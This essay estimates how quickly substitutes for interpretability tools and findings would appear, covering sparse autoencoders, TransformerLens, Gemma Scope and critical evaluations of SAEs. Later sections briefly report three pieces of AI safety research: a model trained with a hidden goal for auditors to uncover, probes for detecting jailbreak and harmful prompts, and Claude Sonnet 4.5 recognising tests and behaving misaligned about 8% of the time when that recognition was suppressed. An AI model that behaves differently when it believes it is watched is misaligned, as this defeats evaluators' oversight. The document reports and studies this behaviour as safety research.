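Two interpretability teams published the same basic finding 19 days apart. On 15 September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which described SAEs trained on two of the Pythia models. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported the finding in a small model that Anthropic had trained itself. Neither team could have done all its work in 19 days, so each would very probably have reached the result without the other's paper.

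The first team's lead on the basic finding was worth very little. Even if knowing that SAEs work was worth 100 researcher-years a year, knowing it 19 days earlier was worth only about 5 researcher-years. Bricken and colleagues also examined individual features in much more detail, and Cunningham and colleagues showed that the method worked on models anyone could download. Other researchers may have taken longer to produce these distinctive parts, so an evaluator should assess them separately.

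We cannot infer from the 19-day gap how replaceable the underlying idea was. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that models store more features than they have neurons, and discussed sparse coding as a way to recover them. That December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted early results from SAEs. Both 2023 teams could draw on this work, and Sharkey was on one of them. Without these earlier suggestions, both papers might have appeared much later, just as Hilbert might not have worked on general relativity without Einstein.

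This case also shows that estimating T from how long a finding had been possible can be misleading. In 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues used a related sparse-coding method to find readable features in BERT, an early language model from Google. The approach had therefore been feasible for at least two years by September 2023, but the next team took only 19 days because interest in the problem had grown so much since 2021. An evaluator who expected the delay to match the time already elapsed might have estimated two years, or one year if they counted from September 2022.

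One pair of papers cannot show how common close rivals are in interpretability. Measuring that would require something like the Protein Data Bank. The nearest equivalent is probably the public archive of submissions to machine-learning conferences such as ICLR, which includes dated papers that reviewers rejected or authors withdrew. An evaluator could take a random sample of interpretability findings and search for submissions from other groups that reported the same result before the first public paper. Readers who know the field would then judge whether each submission was an adequate substitute. The evaluator might also find some rivals who had started but not finished by checking the dates of early code in public repositories.

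The resulting share would not be directly comparable with the 5% in structural biology, because interpretability researchers often post a paper as soon as they finish it, whereas structural biologists keep their results hidden for months. A rival in interpretability has less time to finish before learning of the first result, so fewer duplicates would reach the archive even if just as many teams were working on the same questions.

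## Would someone else soon have built the tool?

Structural biologists' deposits show which teams were close to the same discovery, but nobody keeps a similar record of unfinished tools. To estimate how long researchers would have waited for a substitute (the replacement delay, T), we have to look at which rival tools existed, when they became available, and why people build and maintain tools.

### Many programs, few in common use

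Some of the best evidence that tools are easy to replace comes from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of genes in thousands of individual cells. scRNA-tools, a public catalogue of software for analysing these measurements, listed 1,847 programs in August 2026. *Over 1000 tools reveal trends in the single-cell RNA-seq analysis landscape* (Zappia and Theis, 2021) examined the catalogue when it had 1,059 programs, more than 140 of which could combine data from different samples or kinds of measurement. Most biologists would hardly have noticed if one of those 140 had never existed.

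The catalogue makes substitutes look more plentiful than they are. In 2021, about two thirds of the programs could not be installed from the standard software repositories. Zappia and Theis suggest that many were only meant to demonstrate a method. Around 20% had no clear licence, which can severely restrict how others use the code.

The catalogue counts programs and not users, so it doesn't show exactly how unevenly biologists use them. But Zappia and Theis describe a field organised around a few general toolboxes, chiefly Seurat in R and Scanpy in Python. Many smaller programs read and write the same data formats as these. Use is therefore probably very concentrated, and the fact that a typical program is easy to replace is little evidence that Seurat would be. Even so, Scanpy does much of the same work. Without Seurat, many biologists could have learned Python or waited for another toolbox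 in R.

A successful tool also discourages rivals. Programs that order cells by development were among the first written for this kind of data, but their share of new programs has fallen. Zappia and Theis think this may be because good methods already existed, although biologists may also have lost enthusiasm for the approach. If the first explanation is right, the number of rivals today understates how many people would have built a substitute.

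### Reasons to expect a long wait

Researchers build their careers on publications, and they can evidently get one from a new tool. In 2021, over two thirds of the programs in the single-cell catalogue had a peer-reviewed publication, and about another quarter had a preprint. This suggests there is no shortage of people building tools, even though journals reward being first with a finding more than keeping software in working order.

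Maintaining a tool is harder to turn into a paper than building one. Zappia and Theis counted 165,000 changes to the programs' code and 29,000 reports of problems or requests. At ten minutes each, these took about 32,000 hours, or 18 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. Zappia and Theis give a figure of three and a half person-years, but that assumes somebody working day and night. Ten minutes is also probably too low an average. The argument from incentives is therefore weak for building new tools but much stronger for maintaining them.

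The wait may also be long because groups may build a tool and never release it. Anthropic had a private tool called Garcon, built by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, before TransformerLens existed. Google DeepMind wrote its own tool, Mishax, and made it public only when Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope. These cases suggest that a skilled group can write such software without much difficulty, but that outsiders may wait years to use it. Private tools also affect n, the number of projects that benefit. Anthropic's projects would have lost little without TransformerLens, so an evaluator should mostly count projects by people who had no private alternative.

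Users also gain from a common standard, because they can share code, follow the same tutorials and help each other. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024), which introduces another library for examining and editing models, notes that every such library has its own conventions and syntax for finding activations. Someone who moves between libraries has to rewrite their experiments.

Having a standard library helps the field, but that does not make the particular library that became the standard hard to replace. If TransformerLens had never existed, people would probably have written their tutorials for a different library. The field would have lost the time it took to settle on one, plus any difference in quality. Asking current users whether they could switch to a rival will therefore exaggerate the loss, because switching now would require rewriting years of code that they would never have written for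 TransformerLens if it hadn't existed.

### TransformerLens and its rivals

Before interpretability libraries existed, researchers wrote "hooks", short pieces of code that record or change a model's activations as it runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple experiment in which activating three neurons in a Llama model makes it complete "The truth is the" with the opposite of its usual answer. The intervention takes six lines of code with ordinary hooks and three with the paper's library, NNsight. A library saves much more code when a study requires many interventions in several models.

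Related tools existed before TransformerLens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists BERTViz (2019), exBERT (2020) and InterpreT (2021), which display attention and activations. David Bau, who later worked on NNsight, released the toolkit BauKit in 2022.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. The library's repository dates from 26 August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the interface of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, heavily inspired the library's core features, so Nanda did not have to invent the basic design. He gave outsiders a tool like the one Anthropic's staff already had, and he and others wrote teaching material for it, including much of a widely available interpretability course from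 ARENA, a training programme.

The main rivals to TransformerLens came later. *pyvene*, which introduces a library for intervening on many kinds of neural network, appeared in March 2024, about 19 months after the TransformerLens repository. NNsight was already public by then, because the pyvene paper cites it, and its own paper followed in July. Penzai was public by May, and its paper came out in August.

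The dates of these later projects are only a rough guide to when a direct substitute would have arrived, so T could be shorter or longer than 19 months. Without TransformerLens, somebody might have built a rival sooner because the need was greater, or later because there was less to learn from. Developers also tend to build what an existing good library lacks, and the later projects had different aims from TransformerLens. NNsight can send an experiment to a remote computer that holds a very large model, and pyvene supports interventions that are themselves trained.

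A reasonable guess is that outsiders would have waited 6 to 18 months for a public library of similar quality with similar teaching material. The wait might have been as short as 6 months because BauKit and the private tools show that several people already wanted such software and knew how to write it. Researchers who only needed code for one particular experiment could have written it themselves in days or weeks.

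The libraries have since become closer substitutes. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes how researchers used to have to choose between them. TransformerLens rewrote each model in a standard form, so the same experiment worked on all of them, but somebody had to adapt every new type of model by hand, and its outputs could differ slightly from the original's. NNsight ran the original code from Hugging Face, the company whose free software most people use to load open models, so its outputs matched the original model's exactly, but the names of a model's parts varied from one type to another. Dumas's library, nnterp, adds standard names to NNsight.

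TransformerLens reached a similar compromise in version 3, which wraps the original Hugging Face code instead of rewriting it. According to an update on the funding site Manifund, version 2 supported 200 models and an early release of version 3 could in principle support almost 5,000. The current figure is over 9,000. If TransformerLens had disappeared in 2023, its users would have had no equally convenient alternative, but in late 2026 many could move to nnterp after rewriting some of their code.

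### Who keeps it working?

Nanda did not maintain TransformerLens himself for long. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* records a $90,000 grant in April 2024 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, to Bryce Meyer, who describes himself in *TransformerLens 2.0* as a software engineer with nearly 15 years of experience. Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding* is a 2025 request for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a junior colleague. A total of $30,000 would keep him working on the library until the end of the year, and he later reported that he had enough.

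Meyer then stepped back, and Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026. According to the notes for TransformerLens 3.0, the two had worked together before, and Larson had been contributing since autumn 2025. Users got a new maintainer without a long gap, which suggests that a particular maintainer is fairly easy to replace if there are a few months to hand over and somebody will pay. It does not show that another funder would have come forward if the first had declined, and the request for bridge funding suggests that the money was never secure.

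Maintenance is necessary because the underlying software keeps changing. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning their results in a different form. Dumas says that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, where the code kept running but did something wrong. The automatic tests in nnterp caught the change on the first day. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* shows that the library had reached version 5.22 by 29 October 2026, so maintainers have had many later releases to check.

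For a single repair, T may be only a few days, because an affected user can often fix the problem once they notice it. But many users may have to find and fix the same problem separately. Suppose a maintainer works 230 days a year and a day of their time is worth as much as a day of a researcher's. A year of maintenance makes up for the time it takes if it saves one day on each of 230 projects, or ten days on each of 23. It could be worth considerably more if it prevents people from publishing results that come from silent bugs.

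### Five suites of sparse autoencoders

We can judge how replaceable trained weights are from the dates of the large public suites of SAEs and transcoders.

| Suite | Date | Makers | Main models covered | Includes transcoders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | For the 2B model |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Fudan University and partners | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
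| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Yes |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | No |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Another Alibaba team and Beijing Institute of Technology | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, and part of 8B | No |

The second suite, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), came only three months after Gemma Scope. It has 256 SAEs and transcoders, covering four positions in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B at two widths. The team had almost certainly done some of the work before Gemma Scope appeared, and some of them had already written about transcoders that May. They drew on Gemma Scope for some technical choices and for ideas about what to study, so without it their release might have been later or less complete. Still, the timing is good evidence that researchers would have had a large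 public suite, including transcoders, within about three to nine months.

That may seem surprising given how much computing and storage Gemma Scope required. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, or about 15% as much as it took to train Gemma 2 9B. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

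Training one SAE takes much less compute than training a suite. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of theirs on 4 to 8 billion tokens, in batches of 4,096. With good optimisation, each batch took 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, not counting the time to generate the activations. The full release has over 2,000 SAEs because it includes several versions for most positions in the models. If each took a day, training them all on those eight chips would take five and a half years, but a company with a hundred such sets of chips could finish in three weeks. The compute needed for a suite therefore limits who can make a substitute more than how quickly they can do it.

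Lieberum et al. also chose to store a huge number of activations. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, and they wanted to retrain their SAEs repeatedly. He et al. instead generated activations as they were needed. Their method can train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100, a common data-centre GPU, so universities can train SAEs without petabytes of storage. However, the model has to generate the same activations again for each additional SAE at the same position, and a complete suite is still expensive.

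Gemma Scope 2 was even larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. McDougall and colleagues saved work by adapting the code from the first release, keeping most of its training methods, and using finished single-layer SAEs as the starting point for ones that span several layers. An outside group would have had to develop some of this itself, so the second suite would probably have been harder for outsiders to match than the first.

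Companies also have a motive to release suites for their own models. When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, it said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best family of models for open interpretability research. Alibaba presumably gains in the same way from research on Qwen. This motive makes it more likely that another company would have released a suite if Google DeepMind had not, but that suite would probably have covered the company's own models instead of Gemma.

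The two Alibaba suites show how close together in time such projects can be. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) described the Qwen team's release. About a month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) described a second suite, which He, Wang and colleagues built using 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, and called the first concurrent work. The two suites overlap on Qwen3 1.7B, but the second covers the instruction-following versions of the models, uses public training text and includes more positions in each layer. The second suite had not been released when its paper appeared, and the team promised the code and weights "in the coming months". A paper about a tool can't substitute for the tool, so for this pair T should run until people could download the second suite.

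### Can one model's autoencoders replace another's?

Researchers cannot use an SAE trained on Llama with Gemma. An SAE takes a list of activations of a fixed length and learns what the patterns in that list mean for one layer of one model. Each layer of Qwen3 1.7B produces 2,048 numbers per token, while each layer of Qwen3 8B produces 4,096, so an SAE trained on one cannot take activations from the other. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B produce lists of the same length, but the two models learned to use them differently. The Qwen team therefore trained a separate SAE for every layer of each model.

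SAEs transfer between closely related versions of one model. Zhengfu He and colleagues at Fudan trained SAEs on the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested 64 of them on the instruction-following version. All but the two at the final layer worked without a significant loss of quality. In one middle layer, replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the basic model's prediction error by 0.162 and the instruction-following model's by 0.090. The smaller increase may just mean that conversations are less sensitive to such errors. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by briefly retraining those for the basic versions.

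Whether Llama Scope could have replaced Gemma Scope depends on the user. Someone who wants to know how language models represent dates can probably study Llama instead, though Llama 3.1 8B needs more computing power than Gemma 2 2B. But someone who wants to explain a particular fault in Gemma 2 has to study Gemma 2. A researcher who wants to check a Llama result on a second family of models, as the study of agent memory did using Gemma Scope 2, also needs a suite other than Llama Scope.

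For users who need one particular model, a substitute might never appear. This does not make the tool's value infinite, because people eventually move on to newer models. If L is the number of years during which researchers want to study the model, the formula becomes

value = min(T, L) × n × [d(v − w) + (1 − d)c] − K

Suppose that 80% of Gemma Scope's users could have switched to Llama and would have waited three months. The other 20% needed Gemma 2, and nobody would have trained another suite before they lost interest in that model after 17 months, about when Gemma Scope 2 came out. If every project gains the same amount, the average delay is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 17 = 5.8 months, and the users who could not switch account for more than half of the loss. The 80% is invented, but an evaluator could estimate the real share by asking users why they chose Gemma.

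### Estimates for each kind of tool

The next table gives rough estimates of T. Those for libraries, SAE suites and upkeep use the dates above, while those for model suites and hosted services are closer to guesses.

| Contribution | Plausible delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code for one experiment | Days or weeks | High |
| A shared library like TransformerLens, in 2022 | 6–18 months | Medium |
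| A large SAE suite, for users who can change models | 3–9 months | Medium |
| A large SAE suite for one particular model | Often longer than people want to study the model | Medium |
| A model suite with many checkpoints | 1 year or more | Low |
| A hosted service | 6 months–2 years | Low |
| A new maintainer, if there is money to pay one | 1–6 months | Medium |

A substitute for a model suite would probably take a long time to appear, because nobody can recover checkpoints that the developers did not save. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can train SAEs for an open model years after its release. To replace the Pythia suite, somebody would have had to train a whole family of models again, or a developer would have had to plan for such research before training its next family. The suites that existed when Pythia appeared had far fewer checkpoints, so few developers seem to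 have been planning for this research. But saving more checkpoints adds little to the cost of training a model, and developers might have started doing so as soon as researchers asked.

It is hard to estimate how soon someone else would have built a hosted service, because such a service combines software, computers and relationships with other groups. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models running so that many researchers can experiment on them at once. A model with 530 billion parameters can take up a terabyte of GPU memory, far more than any single GPU has. A competent team could copy the software, but it would also have to pay for the GPUs every month.

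To show why a service like this is needed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, even though much better open models existed. They think hardware and engineering are partly to blame. But some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand, and the TransformerLens documentation encourages beginners to choose them. So only some of these researchers would have used a larger model if they could have.

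NDIF could not replace Neuronpedia, because Neuronpedia's main attraction is its collection of features, labels and graphs. Google DeepMind used it for the public demonstrations of both Gemma Scope releases, and posts on Neuronpedia up to May 2026 describe collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF. Without it, Google DeepMind could have built its own website for Gemma Scope within months. Bringing together features from several companies' models would have taken much longer, and companies might have been reluctant to rely on a site that a rival owned.

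### What coding agents change

AI coding agents can now write and test much of the software in an interpretability library. This should shorten the wait for a substitute, but only the part of it that people spend programming. We can write the delay as a sum:

T = time until someone starts + programming + training + testing and adoption

The numbers in the next table are invented, and they assume that agents reduce programming time by five sixths and leave everything else alone.

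| Stage | Library without agents | Library with agents | SAE suite without agents | SAE suite with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until someone starts | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Programming | 6 months | 1 month | 1.8 months | 0.3 months |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Testing and adoption | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Total delay | 18 months | 13 months | 9.8 months | 8.3 months |

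The library's delay falls by 28% and the SAE suite's by 15%. Agents may also shorten the other stages, since someone who can build a library in a month is more likely to start, and agents can write tests and documentation. But they cannot supply GPUs or give outsiders access to private models.

The maintainers of TransformerLens expect agents to help with the library and have begun to prepare for them. A copy of the repository on GitCode, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, includes a mid-2026 change called "Agentic Workflow Support", which the developers revised after two end-to-end tests. This doesn't show how much time agents save. The jump from 200 supported models to over 9,000 is not good evidence of that either, because most of it came from wrapping Hugging Face's code instead of rewriting each model.

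The single-cell catalogue grew by more than 210 programs a year between June 2018 and September 2021, but by only about 160 a year from then until August 2026. Zappia and Theis had expected it to pass 3,000 programs by the end of 2025 if the earlier pace continued. If agents had already made tools much easier to replace, we might expect new ones to appear faster instead. The slowdown might have other causes, such as a maturing field or curators with less time. The catalogue would also miss the tools that agents make easiest to produce, because a biologist who asks an agent to write a program for one analysis has no reason to publish it.

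The gaps between SAE suites have not obviously shrunk either. Llama Scope followed Gemma Scope by three months in 2024, and Qwen-Scope followed Gemma Scope 2 by five months in 2026. Two pairs are too few to reveal a trend, and the later suites covered more models. There is no direct evidence that agents have shortened the replacement delay for interpretability tools, although it would be surprising if they had not for simple code.

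Agents also affect the other terms in the formula. If a researcher can get working hooks from an agent in an hour, a library saves less effort on each project, so c falls. In the worked example, the tool saved a tenth of a researcher-year on each project that did not depend on it. If that saving drops to a fiftieth of a researcher-year, the average gain per project falls from 0.18 to 0.116 researcher-years. But if agents also let researchers complete twice as many projects, the total gain per year rises from 9 researcher-years to 11.6.

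Code that an AI agent writes for one researcher may contain silent bugs that users of a shared library would have found and reported. Researchers who each generate their own version could get different results without knowing why. A well-tested shared library may remain valuable even when anyone can produce an untested one in an afternoon. More of its value would then come from the people who check and repair it than from whoever wrote the first version.

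## When a tool steers a field's choice of questions

Most of the estimates so far have assumed that researchers who start a project because of a tool are doing something better than they otherwise would have. If they are doing something worse, the tool may harm the field, however many people use it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspects that the field has put too much work into SAEs, although it released two of the largest suites of them.

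### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) showed that sensible people may do the same when they search as a group.

Suppose five researchers can choose among five projects. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. Everyone picks a project, sees all the results, and then picks again. They may as well start with different projects, which gives them a 67% chance of finding at least one 10 that they can all choose in the second round. Each can expect about 11 in total over the two rounds.

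Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one of the projects is worth 5. An unknown project is worth 3 on average, so a researcher who tries one gives up an average of 2 in the first round. The chance of finding a 10 is worth only 1 to that researcher in the second round. All five therefore choose the known project twice, get a total of 10 each, and never find anything better. If one of them had explored, the chance of finding a 10 would have been worth 5 to the whole group, but that researcher alone would have given up the 2.

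Hoelzemann and colleagues tested a similar game with real players. When they revealed a medium-value option, groups earned 5% less and were 56% less likely to find the best outcome. Revealing a low-value option made no significant difference.

They also examined research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early genes had looked poor. The average delay was 2.8 years. Diseases with a moderately promising gene might differ in other ways, so the researchers also used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study when mice have it too. Scientists tend to study such genes early, and how promising they are for a given disease is partly luck. This second analysis confirmed the result.

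The model is about information, and a tool mainly changes costs, but a cheap tool can have a similar effect if it offers a safe route to a moderately good paper. Hoelzemann and colleagues found a weaker effect where latecomers earned less, so we should expect the effect to be strongest in fields that reward the twentieth paper using a method almost as well as the first. A cheap tool can also broaden research, as when easier access to engineered mice widened the range of subjects that biologists studied.

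### How v − w becomes negative

Researchers choose projects partly for their own benefit, so the gain of a tool-dependent project over its alternative, v − w, can be negative. If two projects would each lead to one paper, a researcher may prefer the easier one even if the other would be more useful to the field.

In the earlier worked example, 20% of projects depended on the tool and each of the others saved a tenth of a researcher-year. If v − w is −0.4, the average gain per project is 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. The losses cancel out the savings, so nothing offsets the 3 researcher-years spent building the tool. If v − w is lower still, the tool does harm on average, and a longer replacement delay increases the harm, because without the tool the field would have avoided it for longer. If someone else would soon have released something similar, most of the harm would have happened anyway.

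### Testing SAEs against simpler methods

Researchers hoped SAEs would split a model's activations into the concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so for a long time people judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations and how readable their features looked. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose.

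The usual method for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. The team compared ordinary probes with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

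The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the test used different jailbreaks from the training data. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something like repeat it in capitals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ordinary probe scored over 0.999 on the test prompts.

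Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. An ordinary probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts when it used Gemma Scope's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

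The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported poor results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and because the few clear successes seemed rather contrived.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better. This seems right, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAE features are real, but stronger evidence about whether to use them to detect harmful prompts.

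One task could also be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested SAE probes under normal conditions and in four situations where SAEs might have an advantage: when there were few examples, one answer was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Under normal conditions and in the first two situations, they chose the best of several methods using validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final score. In the other two, they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. SAEs gave no consistent benefit under any of these conditions.

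An SAE probe can fail when the prompts change language. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) but scored only 0.64 on French prompts, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every probe used only the last token of a prompt, 19.6% when only SAE probes could use all the tokens, and 8.7% when every probe could. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from letting SAE probes use more tokens than the others. This study is not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but they had also helped make Gemma Scope and had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

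### Are the features real?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations, so that the right answer was known. The activations combined 3,200 features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. All four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally look respectable. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

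For real models, they compared normal SAEs with versions in which they restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each feature's direction in activation space had to stay close to its random starting value.

| Measure | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
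| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because "close" allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Normal SAEs therefore learn something that random directions lack. But the experiment shows that good scores on the standard measures are poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

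*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives a similar warning. In many settings, SAEs on Pythia models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, scored about as well as SAEs on the trained models.

A readable feature may also miss much of what its label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checking whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 highly interpretable Gemma Scope features, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer. These were the features left after the researchers had excluded most for being too rare or for not responding to shortened versions of their own examples. In SAEs with more features, the average feature responded to a smaller share of the new texts.

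*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that many of the disagreements come from differences in tasks and comparisons. In one benchmark on making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, directions calculated straight from the model's activations scored 84.5, while sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored 42.3. The gap may not be entirely due to the SAEs, because the two methods acted on different layers.

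Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that people who already know what they want to detect or control try simple methods before turning to an SAE. They think SAEs are more promising when people can reuse the same set of features to explore many questions.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

SAEs have their best results in exploration. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) credits them with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models plan ahead. In another study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. SAEs helped, although Marks, who worked on the study, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also effective.

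Smith and colleagues had a smaller success with SAEs during their own negative experiment. One of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected this before training their probes, so SAEs improved the results of the probes that outperformed them. They also point out that someone could use Gemma 2's SAEs to check a dataset intended for a different model.

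Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar problems in their data, then showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too. This makes SAEs look less necessary, but it is easier to find a problem with another method once you know it exists. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would ever have noticed the question marks using only linear probes.

These uses help explain why the team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after reporting its negative results. McDougall and colleagues say they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study models' internal representations and trace complex behaviour. They say the quality of research done with the first suite also encouraged them. In the announcement of Gemma Scope 2, the team mentions earlier studies of hallucinations and models' secret knowledge, and says a new training technique fixes some of the first suite's flaws.

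Releasing SAEs is consistent with doing less research on how to improve them. But the surge in use is weak evidence that the first suite was valuable, because the streetlight effect would also produce a surge. The quality of the resulting research is better evidence, though we would still need to compare it with what the same people would otherwise have done.

### Did released SAEs lead researchers astray?

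The argument that they did has four premises:

1. Released suites made SAE studies much cheaper.
2. Researchers therefore did more of these studies.
3. SAEs are a weak method.
4. The same people would otherwise have done more valuable work.

Releasing SAEs made some studies cheaper. McDougall and colleagues note that a good suite of SAEs costs far more than probes or steering (pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction). Anyone could already try those simpler methods at little cost, so the release removed a disadvantage that might otherwise have discouraged people from using SAEs.

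It is less clear that the released suites caused the enthusiasm. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written in early 2025, describes SAEs as the field's "hot topic" for the previous year and a half. That period began around the time of the first SAE papers on language models, about ten months before Gemma Scope. *EIS XIII* already criticised Anthropic's SAE work in May 2024 for relying on "streetlight demos". Daniel Tan, who says he joined the SAE "bandwagon" and later became disillusioned with this kind of research, recalls being convinced by hearing about a new method for finding circuits with SAEs. These accounts suggest that discoveries attracted many people before the large suites were available. The suites may have kept them working on SAEs longer or brought in others, but Llama Scope followed Gemma Scope so quickly that neither suite alone can have made much difference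 to the total.

SAEs seem to be a weak method for detecting or controlling something already specified. They are at least useful for exploration, though there is too little evidence to say whether other methods would be better at it.

The fourth premise has the least support. Google DeepMind's team says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have progressed faster if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks. But this is mainly a criticism of how the team studied SAEs. The best evidence that simpler methods deserved more attention comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misaligned behaviour because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this recognition by steering, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They got the best steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs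 did no better. Still, people who had not worked on SAEs might have chosen another fashionable method instead of steering.

Interpretability researchers plausibly did too much work on SAEs, but there is little evidence that they did so because others had released SAEs.

### Using a tool to refute a method

Released SAEs also made it easier to find flaws in the method. Three of the five critical studies described above used them.

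| Study | SAEs used |
|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma Scope, and versions retrained on conversations |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope for the main tests |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma Scope, and others from a public benchmark |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Their own, trained with an open library |
| *Automated Interpretability Metrics* | SAEs trained on random and normal Pythia models |

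These studies depended on the releases to different degrees. Smith and colleagues could have used Google DeepMind's SAEs even if the company had kept them private. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and used SAEs with up to a million features, which would have been expensive to train. The study by Tian and colleagues probably depended most on the releases. Its authors each listed a secondary school, Stanford University or no affiliation, and they tested 29 of the larger Gemma Scope SAEs.

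By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues could train each SAE in about 12 hours on one GPU. Training three types of SAE, each in one normal and three restricted versions, at five levels of sparsity, would take 60 runs, or about a month on that GPU. Critics could therefore still have done some tests without a released suite, but more slowly and with smaller SAEs.

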